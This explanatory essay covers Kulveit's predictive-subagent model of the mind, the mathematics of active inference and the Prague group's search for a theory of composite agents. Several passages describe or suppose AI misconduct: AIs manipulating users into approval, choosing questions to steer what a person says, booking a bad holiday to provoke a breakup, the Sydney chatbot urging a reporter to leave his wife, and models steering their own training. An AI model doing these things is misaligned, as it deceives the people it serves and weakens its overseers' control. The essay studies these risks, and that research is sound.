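# Agents made of agents in AI alignment theory and active inference

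## Active inference, alignment theory and the idea of agents made of agents

Many things that people describe as agents consist of other agents. A company has departments made up of employees, a state has ministries and citizens, and a human body has cells that regulate themselves. Some accounts of the mind treat even a single person as a set of parts that want different things. AI alignment researchers who study this pattern call the parts subagents and the whole a superagent. They use the term "hierarchical agency" when it is useful to describe both the whole and its parts as agents.

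Game theory describes how agents on the same level, such as firms or states, deal with each other. There is much less mathematics for the relation between a whole and its parts, and some alignment researchers have looked for it in active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. The most persistent of them belong to the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. Jan Kulveit founded the group after leaving the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, to study a world in which many humans and many AI systems hold some power. The questions are whether active inference can describe both levels at once, what the attempt has produced so far, and whether it has created a lasting connection between alignment research and active inference.

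### The usual picture of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. It is hard because developers mostly shape a system's goals indirectly, through training, and the resulting goals may differ from the ones they intended.

Much of the theory starts from a simplified case with one human and one AI system. Theorists usually write the human's wishes as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and treat the AI as an expected utility maximiser, an agent that keeps its beliefs separate from its utilities and picks the action with the highest average utility. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit told Daniel Filan that this case leaves out too much of the real problem. A person has conflicting desires, so it is unclear what an AI should do even when it serves only one person. Few people work on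 an alternative. *Aligning what?*, part of a review of alignment research, lists Kulveit, the independent researcher Richard Ngo and a handful of organisations, and estimates the total effort as equivalent to five to ten full-time researchers.

### When a collective counts as an agent

Kulveit borrows his working definition of an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict a system's behavior from physical laws, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and goals one ascribes to it. Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance. For Kulveit, a system is an agent if a description of it in terms of beliefs and goals is short and predicts its behavior well. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" describes the cat in a few words, while a physical description would be enormous.

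The test also applies to collectives. *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation between Kulveit and the language model Claude, contrasts a corporation with a random crowd. An observer can often predict a corporation well by ascribing to it goals, strategies and beliefs about the market. This approach doesn't help with a crowd of shoppers in a mall, which is easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds. Both collectives consist of people, so the difference must lie in how the people are organised, but Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of it. A collective doesn't have to be powerful to pass the test, so even a weak one, such as a university's Tea Appreciation Society, can be a superagent.

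### Prediction and the cup of tea

In active inference, the brain uses a generative model, a probabilistic model of how its observations come about, to predict what the senses will deliver next. The signal that travels back up is the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the input. In an older picture of perception, the brain instead takes in sensory data and processes it layer by layer into something abstract.

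Suppose a person predicts that in a few seconds she will be holding a cup of tea. Her hand is empty, so there is an error. She can remove it by concluding that she will not be holding a cup, or she can keep the belief and change the world to match it. In the second case, her brain infers where her arm must be, then how each muscle must contract, and the muscles carry out those predictions. She picks up the cup and the error disappears. On this theory, the same kind of inference produces both perception and movement, which is why it is called active inference.

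Kulveit regards active inference's account of perception as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and its account of action as contested. Filan objected that beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, while desires are supposed to lead us to change the world. If both only reduce error, he asked, why doesn't a person who wants to hold a cup simply look at a photograph of her hand holding one? Kulveit answered that a still photograph rarely fits everything else the model predicts, and that a good enough fake does deceive people. In the rubber hand experiments, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the subject's hidden real hand in time with each other, and subjects come to treat the rubber hand as their own. Kulveit granted that eyes and muscles differ, but placed the difference at the edge of the system, where a muscle can act on an error and a photoreceptor can only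 signal one. That seems a fair reply, but it narrows the claim to perception and action sharing a method of calculation. Something else must still determine which errors the body acts on.

### Two free energies

The quantity that an active inference agent reduces when it perceives is variational free energy. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give a form that translates, with slightly different letters, to

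F = Σₛ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here o is the observation the agent has just received and s is a possible hidden state of the world. The generative model is p(o, s), the probability it gives to that state and observation together. The agent's current belief is q(s), the probability it assigns to each state, and the sum runs over all states. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* points out that a "belief" in this technical sense is a probabilistic representation and need not be anything a person would recognise as believing.

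The formula is useful because F equals the surprise of the observation, −ln p(o), plus a term that measures how far q is from the exact answer Bayes' rule would give. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. The second term is never negative, so F is an upper bound on surprise. Applying Bayes' rule exactly often takes too much computation, but an agent can calculate F from its own belief and model. Adjusting q lowers F until the belief is as good as it can get. The surprise remains, and the agent can then reduce it only by revising its model or by acting to change what it observes.

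Planning needs another quantity because the agent has not yet made the observations. Expected free energy scores a plan on what the agent expects to observe if it follows that plan. In the version that van Oostrum and colleagues use, it is the negative of the sum of two terms. The first is the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states, and the second is the average log-probability of the expected observations under a distribution that describes what the agent prefers. Lower scores are better, so a plan's score improves if the agent expects the plan to lead to preferred outcomes or to tell it more about hidden states.

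They illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss. The agent does not know which is which, but a cue at a third location shows where the reward is. The agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm once inside. On the first move, it goes to the cue with about 30 percent probability, compared with 27 percent for each arm. The difference is small because the agent chooses its plan at random, with better plans more likely. If the cue indicates the right arm, the agent then enters that arm with 52 percent probability and the left arm with 8 percent.

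*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) shows that expected utility maximisers seek information in mazes of this kind, which advocates of active inference have used to argue that such agents ignore it. With a reward of 1 and a loss of −1, gambling on an arm is worth 0 on average and visiting the cue first is worth 1, so a maximiser that compares whole plans visits the cue first. An expected utility maximiser already values information that helps it get what it wants, and expected free energy adds a value for information whether or not the agent has a use for it.

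### Preferences written as probabilities

Kulveit observes that an agent driven by prediction alone would explore a little and then make its surroundings more predictable. An agent's goals come from the preference prior, a probability distribution that assigns high probability to the outcomes it wants. The early literature used the term "fixed priors", which Kulveit finds unfortunate. His example is body temperature. Evolution has fixed the prediction that it will be normal, so a cold person cannot get used to the cold by updating that prediction, and the prediction error persists until she acts. Over her lifetime, she also learns to expect that she will wear a jacket outdoors on cold days. This expectation then works as a goal, so she fetches the jacket.

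In computer models, the programmer has to set the preferences that evolution sets in living things. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that the field has hardly studied how to specify these preferences, and their experiment suggests that the choice matters. They gave four agents the same navigation task on a grid and varied only the preferences. Agents with intermediate goals along the route performed best, but learned less about how their environment worked.

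A preference prior is close to a utility function. If the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability, then the preference term in expected free energy is exactly expected utility. If we set aside the value of information, an agent that minimises expected free energy therefore maximises expected utility. Conversely, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) turns rewards into preferences by making each outcome's preferred probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the outcome's reward and the constant β sets how strongly the agent cares about reward.

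A small example from Kuhn shows both the match and its limits. A paraglider can climb a 1 km mountain, with a 0.6 probability of success, or a 1.5 km mountain, with a 0.4 probability. If he fails, he ends up in a chasm at height 0. If reward is height and the constant is 1, the preferred probabilities are about 0.33 for the lower summit, 0.55 for the higher and 0.12 for the chasm. Because the paraglider will see directly where he ends up, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the predicted outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. The last row of the table adds an option Kuhn does not consider, tossing a fair coin to choose the mountain.

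| Option | Chance of lower summit, higher summit, chasm | Expected log-preference | Entropy | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mountain | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | −1.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Higher mountain | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | −1.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Coin toss | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | −1.50 | 1.03 | 0.47 |

The options have equal scores in the log-preference column. An expected utility maximiser who cares about average height would also be indifferent between them, since the average is 0.6 km in every row. When entropy is included, the active inference agent is still indifferent between the mountains but strictly prefers the coin toss. No expected utility maximiser can have these preferences, because it never values a mixture of two options more than the better of the two.

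Kuhn instead points out that a cautious climber, for whom each extra metre matters less than the last, would choose the lower mountain, while the active inference agent does not. This is weaker evidence against active inference than it looks, because the agent also chooses the lower mountain if the modeller puts the cautious utilities into the preference prior in place of the raw heights. Kuhn's formal result is more informative. He limits how much information an expected utility maximiser can process while deliberating, a form of bounded rationality. The limited agent behaves exactly like an active inference agent when it can observe the state of the world, and slightly differently when the state is hidden. Da Costa and colleagues show that, even with preferences concentrated entirely on the best outcomes, the standard planning scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead.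 A recursive version, in which the agent assumes that its later choices will also minimise expected free energy, does so over any finite number of steps.

So under those conditions, active inference does contain expected utility as a special case, as is often said. Kulveit likes that active inference tries to express everything as roughly one type of thing, a belief. For a theory of composite agents, the hope is that goals expressed as beliefs will be easier to combine across levels. Sources differ on how literally to treat goals as beliefs. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution separate from the generative model and assume it is given to the agent. On their reading, beliefs and goals share a mathematical form but remain two objects, which is a smaller departure from expected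 utility theory than the claim that goals are beliefs suggests.

### Boundaries and the free energy principle

Describing an agent inside a larger agent also requires saying where each one ends. Active inference defines this boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) divides the blanket into sensory states and active states, which for a person are roughly the sense organs and the muscles. Anyone who knew everything passing through them would learn nothing more about the outside world by looking into the brain. Blankets can also sit inside other blankets, as cells do within a body, and some models of collectives use this nesting.

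The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a much broader thesis, also starts from the blanket. It holds that any system that keeps such a boundary over time will look as if it were minimising variational free energy. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* distinguishes the principle, which is an account of self-organisation, from active inference, which is a scheme for choosing actions. Writers often conflate the two. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) goes further and argues that one can set up active inference without the principle. A researcher can therefore use active inference to model a company or a committee without taking a position on the principle. Kulveit is unsure whether trying to explain everything with the principle goes too far.

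The distinction matters for agents made of agents because the principle's proponents apply it to stones as well as to people and societies. If a stone has a Markov blanket, finding one around a company does not show that the company is an agent. To establish that it is one, a theorist has to show that ascribing beliefs and preferences to the company itself helps to predict what it does.

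## Kulveit's 2018 model of the mind as many predictive subagents

A cold person fetches a jacket because of a fixed preference for warmth. People have many such preferences, and these often conflict. In December 2018, Kulveit suggested in a blog post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, that these preferences behave like separate agents inside the brain. He knew of no earlier attempt to combine subagents with the predictive theory of the brain. He warned readers that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience, and that he trusted the research questions at the end of the post more than the details of the model. He thought a utility function was probably a poor description of human motivation even if the model was wrong.

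### Subagents inside a predictive brain

Kulveit starts from the active inference picture, in which the brain has a generative model with many layers, from raw sensation up to abstract ideas. To this he adds the preferences that evolution has fixed. He guesses that many of these preferences work through something like a subprogram that tracks one variable, "predicts" that the variable will be in its desired state, and signals a prediction error when it isn't. The error creates a need to act. One subprogram might track hunger and another social status, which takes far more computation to estimate.

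These subprograms share one body, so an action that removes one error can make another worse. In the comments on the post, Kulveit added that each subprogram is "quite agenty" and optimises some utility function. Each subprogram has no direct contact with people or objects, only with abstract variables deep in the generative model. Other subagents are potential competitors, and some probably have enough computing power to model their rivals. He called the result an "internal game theoretical mess".

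The brain uses a great deal of energy, which tightly limits how much it can compute. Only a small part of its activity is conscious, and much of that part involves dealing with other people and justifying the person's behaviour to them.

Kulveit acknowledged that theories of a divided mind are common, but thought that most of them make the parts either too complex or too simple. Psychologists often describe subpersonalities that are almost complete people, which explains a human in terms of smaller humans. The parts in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* are sometimes as simple as logic gates. Kulveit wanted something in between, but he stated his hypothesis only in words, without equations, so nobody could test it as it stood. When a commenter asked for a numerical version, he replied that one trained end to end on human data did not seem feasible.

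### Two obstacles to learning what a person wants

Many alignment proposals rely on value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do or say. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the AI looks for the goals that would make a person's behaviour sensible. To do this it needs some idea of what the person believes, because a man with an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain or may just like carrying it.

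In Kulveit's model, one can hardly separate beliefs from motivations, because a motivation affects the world only through a generative model full of beliefs. His example is a person who strongly predicts failure and suffering. This person may act in ways that bring them about, because doing so reduces prediction error. An AI that took the behaviour as evidence of preference would conclude that the person wants to fail. Kulveit also doubts that a person's values extend to situations their generative model doesn't cover, so there may be no fact about what they would want in those situations.

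The other obstacle is that a mind may have no utility function even if each of its subagents has one. Kulveit illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing, so a player always scores more in a single round by defecting. Suppose that each player copies the other's last move, and that one of them defects once by mistake. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. An observer who mistook the pair for a single agent would see it alternate between two outcomes, with the same options open to it every time, and never settle on mutual cooperation, which would serve both players better. The sequence of outcomes does not reveal any well-behaved preferences of the pair, even though each player's goals are clear.

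Kulveit expects people to be this incoherent only some of the time. If one subagent is in control, as it may be in a narrow task, the person should behave much like an expected utility maximiser. They may also do so for a while if the subagents strike a bargain. The worst incoherence should arise when the subagents are stuck in a non-cooperative equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own behaviour. He points out that people exchange shares for money fairly consistently, but trade money against free time or friendship at very different rates in different situations. That fits the model, but a single agent that is bad at comparing unlike things would behave the same way.

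### Four meanings of alignment with a human

If a person is made of subagents, it is unclear what an AI should be aligned with. For example, someone might be torn between working late and seeing friends, and usually work late. Kulveit distinguishes four possibilities.

An AI could align itself with the outcome of the internal contest, for instance by doing what the person would approve of. It would then help with the late work, and the part that misses the friends would have no influence. A very capable AI might also learn to manipulate the person into approving.

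The AI could instead ask, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where it starts out uncertain about the human's goal and learns it by interacting with the human. But different subagents respond to different questions, such as one about promotion prospects and one about loneliness, so an AI can strongly influence the result by choosing its questions carefully. Kulveit notes that an AI that merely seeks approval can gain the same influence, because once the person's reactions affect its reward, it can act to provoke a reaction from a particular subagent.

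A third option is to model the whole person, including how the subagents resolve their conflicts, perhaps by training a large neural network on a lot of human data. But a model this detailed might itself be a mind that people could mistreat, and the balance among its subagents may shift if the AI runs it with more computing power than a brain has.

The last option is to define an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what the human wants it to do, which leaves much of the interpretation of "wants" to the AI. Kulveit imagines such an AI settling on serving one part of the mind, which in turn wants the AI to serve it. There may be several stable arrangements of this kind, one for the ambitious part and another for the sociable one, and then the result is as arbitrary as it is with questions. The AI would still need some internal model of the person's wants, and Kulveit finds it much less clear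 how anyone could establish that a system is aligned in this sense.

Many proposals also deal only with the part of the mind that talks. If that part specialises in tracking social rules, an AI that learns from what it says will mostly learn the norms of the surrounding society. A person's preference is also often largely a preference to agree with other people, based on simulating what they would think. Kulveit therefore suggests it may be easier to learn the values of five people who interact closely than those of one person observed alone.

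### Research questions about divided minds

Kulveit proposes several research directions, including learning from such a group and inverse game theory, which would mean inferring the objectives of several agents from how they interact. He also asks how a brain with limited resources decides which details of the world to model.

Kulveit raises two further questions about what happens after an AI has learned a person's system of motivations. If some process then selects for coherent, utility-maximising behaviour, the subagents might come to agree, or one might take control and eliminate the rest. The resulting system would look perfectly rational but could have lost most of what the person cared about. The second question is what happens if the system becomes less computationally bounded, meaning it can think for longer or with more resources. Some subagents may gain more from this than others,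 and even if all gain equally, they may settle on a different outcome.

This matters for iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme that repeatedly gives a human or a model extra help with thinking and trains a new model to reproduce the result. Kulveit thinks the scheme can probably carry any property forward if every step preserves it, but he doesn't know whether a step would preserve the balance among subagents. In 2024, he told Filan that he did not expect a human to remain in the same equilibrium after a few steps of amplification.

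The model also has some encouraging implications. Subagents should easily agree that it is better not to die a horrible death, so an AI would not have to resolve every conflict among them to avoid the worst outcomes. It might also be safe to build an AI from bounded subagents that interact only with their neighbours and do not care about the outside world. Kulveit recommends that people work on their own inner conflicts, since it seems safer to align AI with humans whose subagents agree.

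### The dispute over active inference

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who accepted most of the 2018 post's conclusions but did not think they followed from predictive processing, the broader theory to which active inference belongs. Some versions of active inference reproduce expected utility planning exactly, so the theory alone does not make goals harder to identify. Standard decision theory already has trouble separating beliefs from desires, since in its Jeffrey–Bolker version quite different combinations of probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences. The commenter also found it odd to use Friston's ideas to argue that a collection of agents does not behave like one agent, since Friston expects very many kinds of system to behave like agents.

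Kulveit replied that predictive processing in the narrow sense covers only perception, and that adding action doesn't explain where goals come from. Friston's explanation is that an organism must stay within a limited range of states to keep existing, and Kulveit gave a 10 percent chance that this is the complete answer. He gave 95 percent to the predictive account of perception, 60 percent to active inference as a basic design principle of the brain, and 99 percent to the importance of limited computation. He gave 80 percent to his own hypothesis that evolution inserted goal-directed subagents into this predictive machinery.

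These numbers partly support the critic. If the hypothesis required active inference, it could not be more probable than active inference itself, so Kulveit must have thought subagents could exist without it. He said that one of his research questions, how subagents scale, can be asked "even without active inference".

Kulveit drew one distinct prediction from active inference, that people are biased towards actions that prove their models right, even when those actions harm them. The commenter agreed that people do this but suspected a social cause, because people benefit from looking right in front of others. To tell the explanations apart, the commenter proposed misleading a non-social animal about how far it had pushed an object towards a target, then restoring accurate feedback. An animal driven by prediction error might move the object back to where it had believed it to be before continuing.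 The commenter admitted that the test has confounders, since an animal might also go back because it trusts a familiar route. In his conversation with Filan, Kulveit extended the prediction to wishful thinking. Someone who hopes to meet a friend should more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's, and many known cognitive biases might come from the brain having trouble telling wishes from expectations. The case for active inference in this model rests on claims like these, though the argument about divided minds doesn't depend on them.

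The same commenter thought it would be good news if the mind turned out to be a collection of agents with their own utility functions. The commenter wrote that aligning an AI with such a collection is "not too hard", given a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among the agents. Kulveit did not respond to this point in the thread.

### The self-unalignment problem

More than four years later, Kulveit and Rose Hadshar responded with *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), which restates the issue without active inference. They treat alignment as a relation between an AI and a human, and ask whether humans are aligned with themselves in that sense. In their simplified model, a human has a set of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a mechanism that turns the parts' wishes into actions. The parts may or may not be agents.

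If a user asks for help to be more productive, an AI that follows the output of this mechanism could succeed by making the user stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. An AI that serves the parts instead, and replaces the user's own way of weighing them with a better one, can go wrong in the opposite direction. In another example, a user asks for help choosing a holiday with a partner. The AI simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke the quarrel. An AI that learns to represent the whole person might do either of these things or something else, depending on which parts are easiest to represent and how each one scales.

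*The self-unalignment problem* replies to the proposal of a fair division that bargaining among more capable parts might work but could also turn out badly. It treats specifying a good bargaining process as the hard core of the problem, restated. It discusses a theorem by the alignment researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for another, it must increasingly favour the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. If one player consistently gives each day's observations twice the probability that the other does, its relative weight doubles daily and is about a thousand times larger after ten days. Applied to a mind, this favours parts whose values are easy to compute, because they have more resources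 left for prediction. The paper calls the result "somewhat cruel". The 2018 commenter had only claimed that alignment would be manageable once someone found a fair division, so the two sides differ mainly about how hard it is to find one.

Kulveit and Hadshar's real-world example is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter in 2023 that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people saw a misaligned system, but Sydney also gave the reporter a striking story, which he presumably wanted. Kulveit and Hadshar use the example to argue that almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some reading if nobody has specified how the AI should handle conflicting wishes. They do not argue that Sydney was in fact aligned.

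In the comments, Charlie Steiner defended AI systems that consider what people want their preferences to be. He accepted that this can lead to many stable outcomes but thought plenty of them would be good. Kulveit answered that he was less worried about the number of outcomes than about reaching a bad one through a process nobody understands. He would expect reasonable results from humans who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of GPT models that each decided how to train the next. His concern about the process is a better objection than the 2018 worry about uniqueness, since people also have many ways to resolve an inner conflict and can live with several of them.

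### Later work on the 2018 questions

Kulveit did not return to inverse game theory or to learning from small groups in either the 2023 post or the interview with Filan. Other questions have received more attention. The need to describe parts and wholes together led the Prague group to search for a theory of hierarchical agency, and later work on coalitions covers subagents' incentives to cooperate. In a comment on the 2023 post, Micah Carroll pointed to his own work on reward functions that change over time and that an AI can influence. He regards it as formalizing some of the ways humans are not aligned with themselves.

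Kulveit himself has given the most attention to the question about computational limits. In 2024, he told Filan that his group was working on models of boundedly rational agents, and suggested studying the question with board games. A researcher could take a fixed position, let two equally matched players play it out many times, and then repeat this with stronger pairs. The expected result can change with the players' strength even though they remain equally matched. For example, if White can win a chess position only through a sequence of twenty precise moves, two beginners will rarely find the sequence and may share the points about evenly, while two strong chess programs will find it and White will win every time.

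## The Prague group's search for a theory of hierarchical agency

Kulveit's 2018 model dealt with conflict inside a single mind. In 2022, he and Tomáš Gavenčiak started the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group to study the same kind of conflict at scales ranging from the parts of one person to companies, states and large populations of AI systems. The group belongs to the Center for Theoretical Studies at Charles University, a small institute where physicists work alongside evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. A nonprofit also supports the group, which lets it pay competitive salaries. Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech were its first collaborators, and it already had funding when it announced its plans.

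### Alignment interfaces

The announcement starts from the idea of an alignment interface, a boundary between two systems with different goals. One such interface lies between an AI system and its developers, and another lies between those developers and their government. Each interface has its own alignment problem, and researchers often work on one and set the others aside. For example, they may try to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and assume that this AI will then deal with politics. That makes sense if the problems hardly affect each other, but the group thinks there is a good chance that they interact strongly. If a company aligns a narrow AI that is very good at modelling and persuading people, it solves its own alignment problem but exposes everyone else to persuasion that serves the company.

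The group planned to work on humans whose parts want different things, which led to the 2023 post on self-unalignment. In its announcement, the group warned that an AI successfully aligned with such a person may have a reason to make the person more consistent, and that this pressure could be harmful. The group also wanted to study ecosystems of AI services in which no single system is strong enough to take over, and to ask whether patterns of behaviour in such an ecosystem could acquire goals of their own. Its most ambitious plan was to find mathematics for the relation between a composite agent and its parts. It called the lack of such mathematics one of the critical bottlenecks for alignment.

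Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in the comments. He wrote that the interface between developers and a single AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. In his view, nobody has a plan for the technical problem, and solving it takes quite different skills from persuading a government or stopping an employee from selling the code to China. He thought drawing all the interfaces in one diagram made people feel that work on the easier problems would help with the hard one.

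Kulveit replied that Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps in what AI can do, while he himself expects mostly gradual change. In that case, the most powerful AI system would still be much weaker than the rest of the world put together, and politics would become strange well before anything decisive happened. People would then have to keep an ecosystem of systems in balance. Kulveit thought mathematics could help with this, much as the theory of mutually assured destruction helped prevent nuclear war.

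Other commenters were not satisfied. One thought that Kulveit had bundled several independent assumptions under the word "continuity", and another shared Yudkowsky's reaction but did not think the real disagreement was about the speed of change. They have a point, because although gradual progress would make the other interfaces more important, work on them might still contribute nothing to the technical problem. Kulveit's argument about divided minds, which he repeated to Filan in 2024, is a better answer because it brings the relation between parts and wholes into the interface that Yudkowsky considers decisive.

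### Relations between a whole and its parts

The group calls most existing game theory "horizontal" and wants a "vertical game theory" for relations between wholes and their parts. Kulveit's main example of a vertical relation is a cult. In ordinary language, a cult exploits its members, but this is hard to express with utility functions. The members approve of what they are doing and their goals now match the cult's, so a researcher who checked only whether each member was getting what he wanted would find nothing wrong. Kulveit thinks the members have lost agency to the superagent, in this case the cult. An observer can often predict a committed member best by treating him as a slightly robotic human who carries out the group's strategy.

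A family that works well is the opposite case. It has some agency of its own, and its members can do more of what they want because they belong to it. Kulveit hopes his own mind is like this. He wants to reduce the risks from AI, drink good tea and spend time with his partner, and he would like each of these desires to be better off as part of him than alone.

Agency can also move too far towards the parts, so that the superagent becomes weak or falls apart. Filan pointed out that many people want to be part of something larger, which he thought might explain some of the appeal of religion, so a weak superagent can be a loss for its members too. He suggested cancer as another example, and Kulveit agreed that it involves a part breaking its contract with the whole. Filan also wondered whether the tumour should count as a new superagent. If so, the same cells are defecting from one whole while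 helping to form another.

Kulveit's most frequent example is a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal. Similarly, a country may want its citizens to be more patriotic, and a cult may want its members to be more cultish. In each case the whole has a goal about the goals of its parts. Several superagents can also compete for the same person. For example, a team may come into conflict with the company it belongs to, partly over the loyalty of individual employees.

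All of these descriptions treat agency as something that a whole and its parts can gain, lose or take from each other. Kulveit told Filan that it is an open question how to measure this formally. Until then, "the cult takes agency from its members" is a useful metaphor.

### Three conditions for a theory

Kulveit made several attempts to write an introduction to these ideas and never finished one, which is why his 2024 post, *Hierarchical Agency*, is a conversation with Claude. In it, he sets three conditions for a good formalism:

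1. Objects at different levels of the hierarchy are of the same type.
2. The formalism is expressive enough to describe real-world situations.
3. The objects are agents, which means that they somehow represent intentionality.

A theory that meets the first condition is scale-free. In Kulveit's example of a theory that fails it, agents vote and produce a contract, but the contract is not an agent, so it cannot take part in another vote one level up. In a scale-free theory, a person's desire for tea, the person, her employer and her country would all be the same kind of mathematical object, and nobody would have to declare that individual humans are the only real agents. Richard Ngo prefers to call such theories "coalitional", because a hierarchical theory can still treat each level differently.

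The real-world situations Kulveit has in mind include conflicts between levels and cases like the cult, where the superagent gains agency as its parts lose it. He also wants the theory to allow different levels to hold different beliefs, so that a corporation can have a view of the world that its employees do not share. The last condition requires the objects to have something like goals and beliefs, as players in a game do.

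The lack of a privileged level also matters inside AI systems. A commenter on the 2022 announcement, who was developing a theory of how values form during training, described a neural network with three layers. It can be called one agent or three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training process is the same either way. Suppose the training rewards manipulating people, solving mathematical problems and helping people, and each layer specialises completely in one of these tasks. If training for a task changes only the layer that performs it, the layers end up with different values and the network's behaviour is a compromise between them, though real networks are much less tidy. Kulveit replied that this was basically his own 2018 idea of agent-like parts, and that if "agent" just means something that an intentional description fits well, the boundaries between agents will naturally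 be fluid.

### The comparison with game theory

Kulveit explains his ambition by comparing it with the invention of game theory. Before John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others made the subject mathematical, people knew a lot about conflict and cooperation, but the knowledge was scattered across military manuals, gambling theory, books on board games and works of ethics. He suspects that most people thought mathematics suited physics and had little to offer on something as human as betrayal. A mathematically minded person might still have noticed that writers on war and writers on board games were confused in similar ways. Kulveit sees similar gaps today wherever people discuss wholes and parts. He also admires Claude Shannon's information theory, which gave a precise meaning to information, another concept that had seemed too vague for mathematics.

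These examples show that mathematics can sometimes capture vague concepts. They don't show that it is likely to do so here, because game theory and information theory are among the great successes of the last century, and failed attempts to formalize vague concepts are forgotten. Kulveit told Filan that the project was "a bit of a moonshot" and that it had taken some of the century's best mathematicians to invent game theory.

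Kulveit would most like a formal theory to express kindness, in the sense in which people advise each other to be kind to themselves. Some people suppress many of their own desires and live under what he calls an internal dictatorship. Others get their desires to cooperate, so that each part can trust the whole. The theory should be able to tell these arrangements apart and describe changes in a person's values that we would consider fair. In a proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit complains that nobody has written down the equations for it.

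The same theory would apply to an AI that has learned several goals. Developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and one could think of a model as containing a part for each goal. If the model later helps prepare its own training data, the balance between the parts can shift with each round. Kulveit wants to be able to specify in advance which shifts are acceptable. He also worries about corporations and states that move more and more of their thinking from people to AI systems, and wants to know what could keep such superagents kind to people they no longer need.

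### Existing formalisms and where they fall short

Game theory meets the third condition, since its players have preferences and strategies. It meets the first less easily, because a player, a coalition and a game are usually different kinds of object. It also doesn't usually express what the company in the employee example wants when it wants loyalty, which is for its workers' preferences to change. In a standard model of employment, a company can pay its workers in a way that makes effort worthwhile for them, but their preferences stay the same.

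Claude, rather than Kulveit, made several of the other assessments in the 2024 conversation. Mechanism design, which studies rules that lead self-interested agents to a desired result, treats the agents and the mechanism as different types of object. Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice, can be nested inside each other but describe actions better than goals. Category theory, a very general branch of mathematics, is good for combining objects into larger objects of the same type but may be too abstract to reveal much about intentions. Claude phrased many of these points as questions, so they are closer to a first survey than a proof that the frameworks cannot be adapted.

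Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of individuals, for instance by voting. Kulveit objects that the result is typically not an agent. This objection is slightly too broad, because one branch of the theory looks for rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, which is the same type of object. However, the group ranking may not exist. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a circle instead of a ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can fail to produce a consistent ranking unless one voter is a dictator.

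Kulveit's stronger objection to social choice theory is that it describes influence in only one direction, from the parts to the whole. The theory takes individual preferences as given, so it has no natural way to describe a whole that wants its parts' preferences to change.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, developed Cartesian frames, which describe an agent by what it can do. A frame is like a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of its environment, and the resulting world in each cell. A researcher can draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places, which makes frames attractive for a theory of parts and wholes. But the table doesn't represent what the agent wants or believes, so it can't express that a cult wants its members to be more cultish. Kulveit had hoped somebody would add goals to Cartesian frames, but by the time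 he spoke to Filan, he had concluded that nobody had. He likes Garrabrant's later work on factored sets, but thinks it also lacks several things he needs.

Kulveit's favorite existing model is a market and its traders. Traders influence the market by buying and selling, and the market influences the traders through prices, which determine who makes money and who goes broke. Some alignment research already builds a reasoner this way. In logical induction, simple traders bet on mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet, and the market prices serve as the reasoner's probabilities. Caspar Oesterheld has worked on a related scheme in which tiny agents bid for control over a larger agent's next action and receive the reward that follows.

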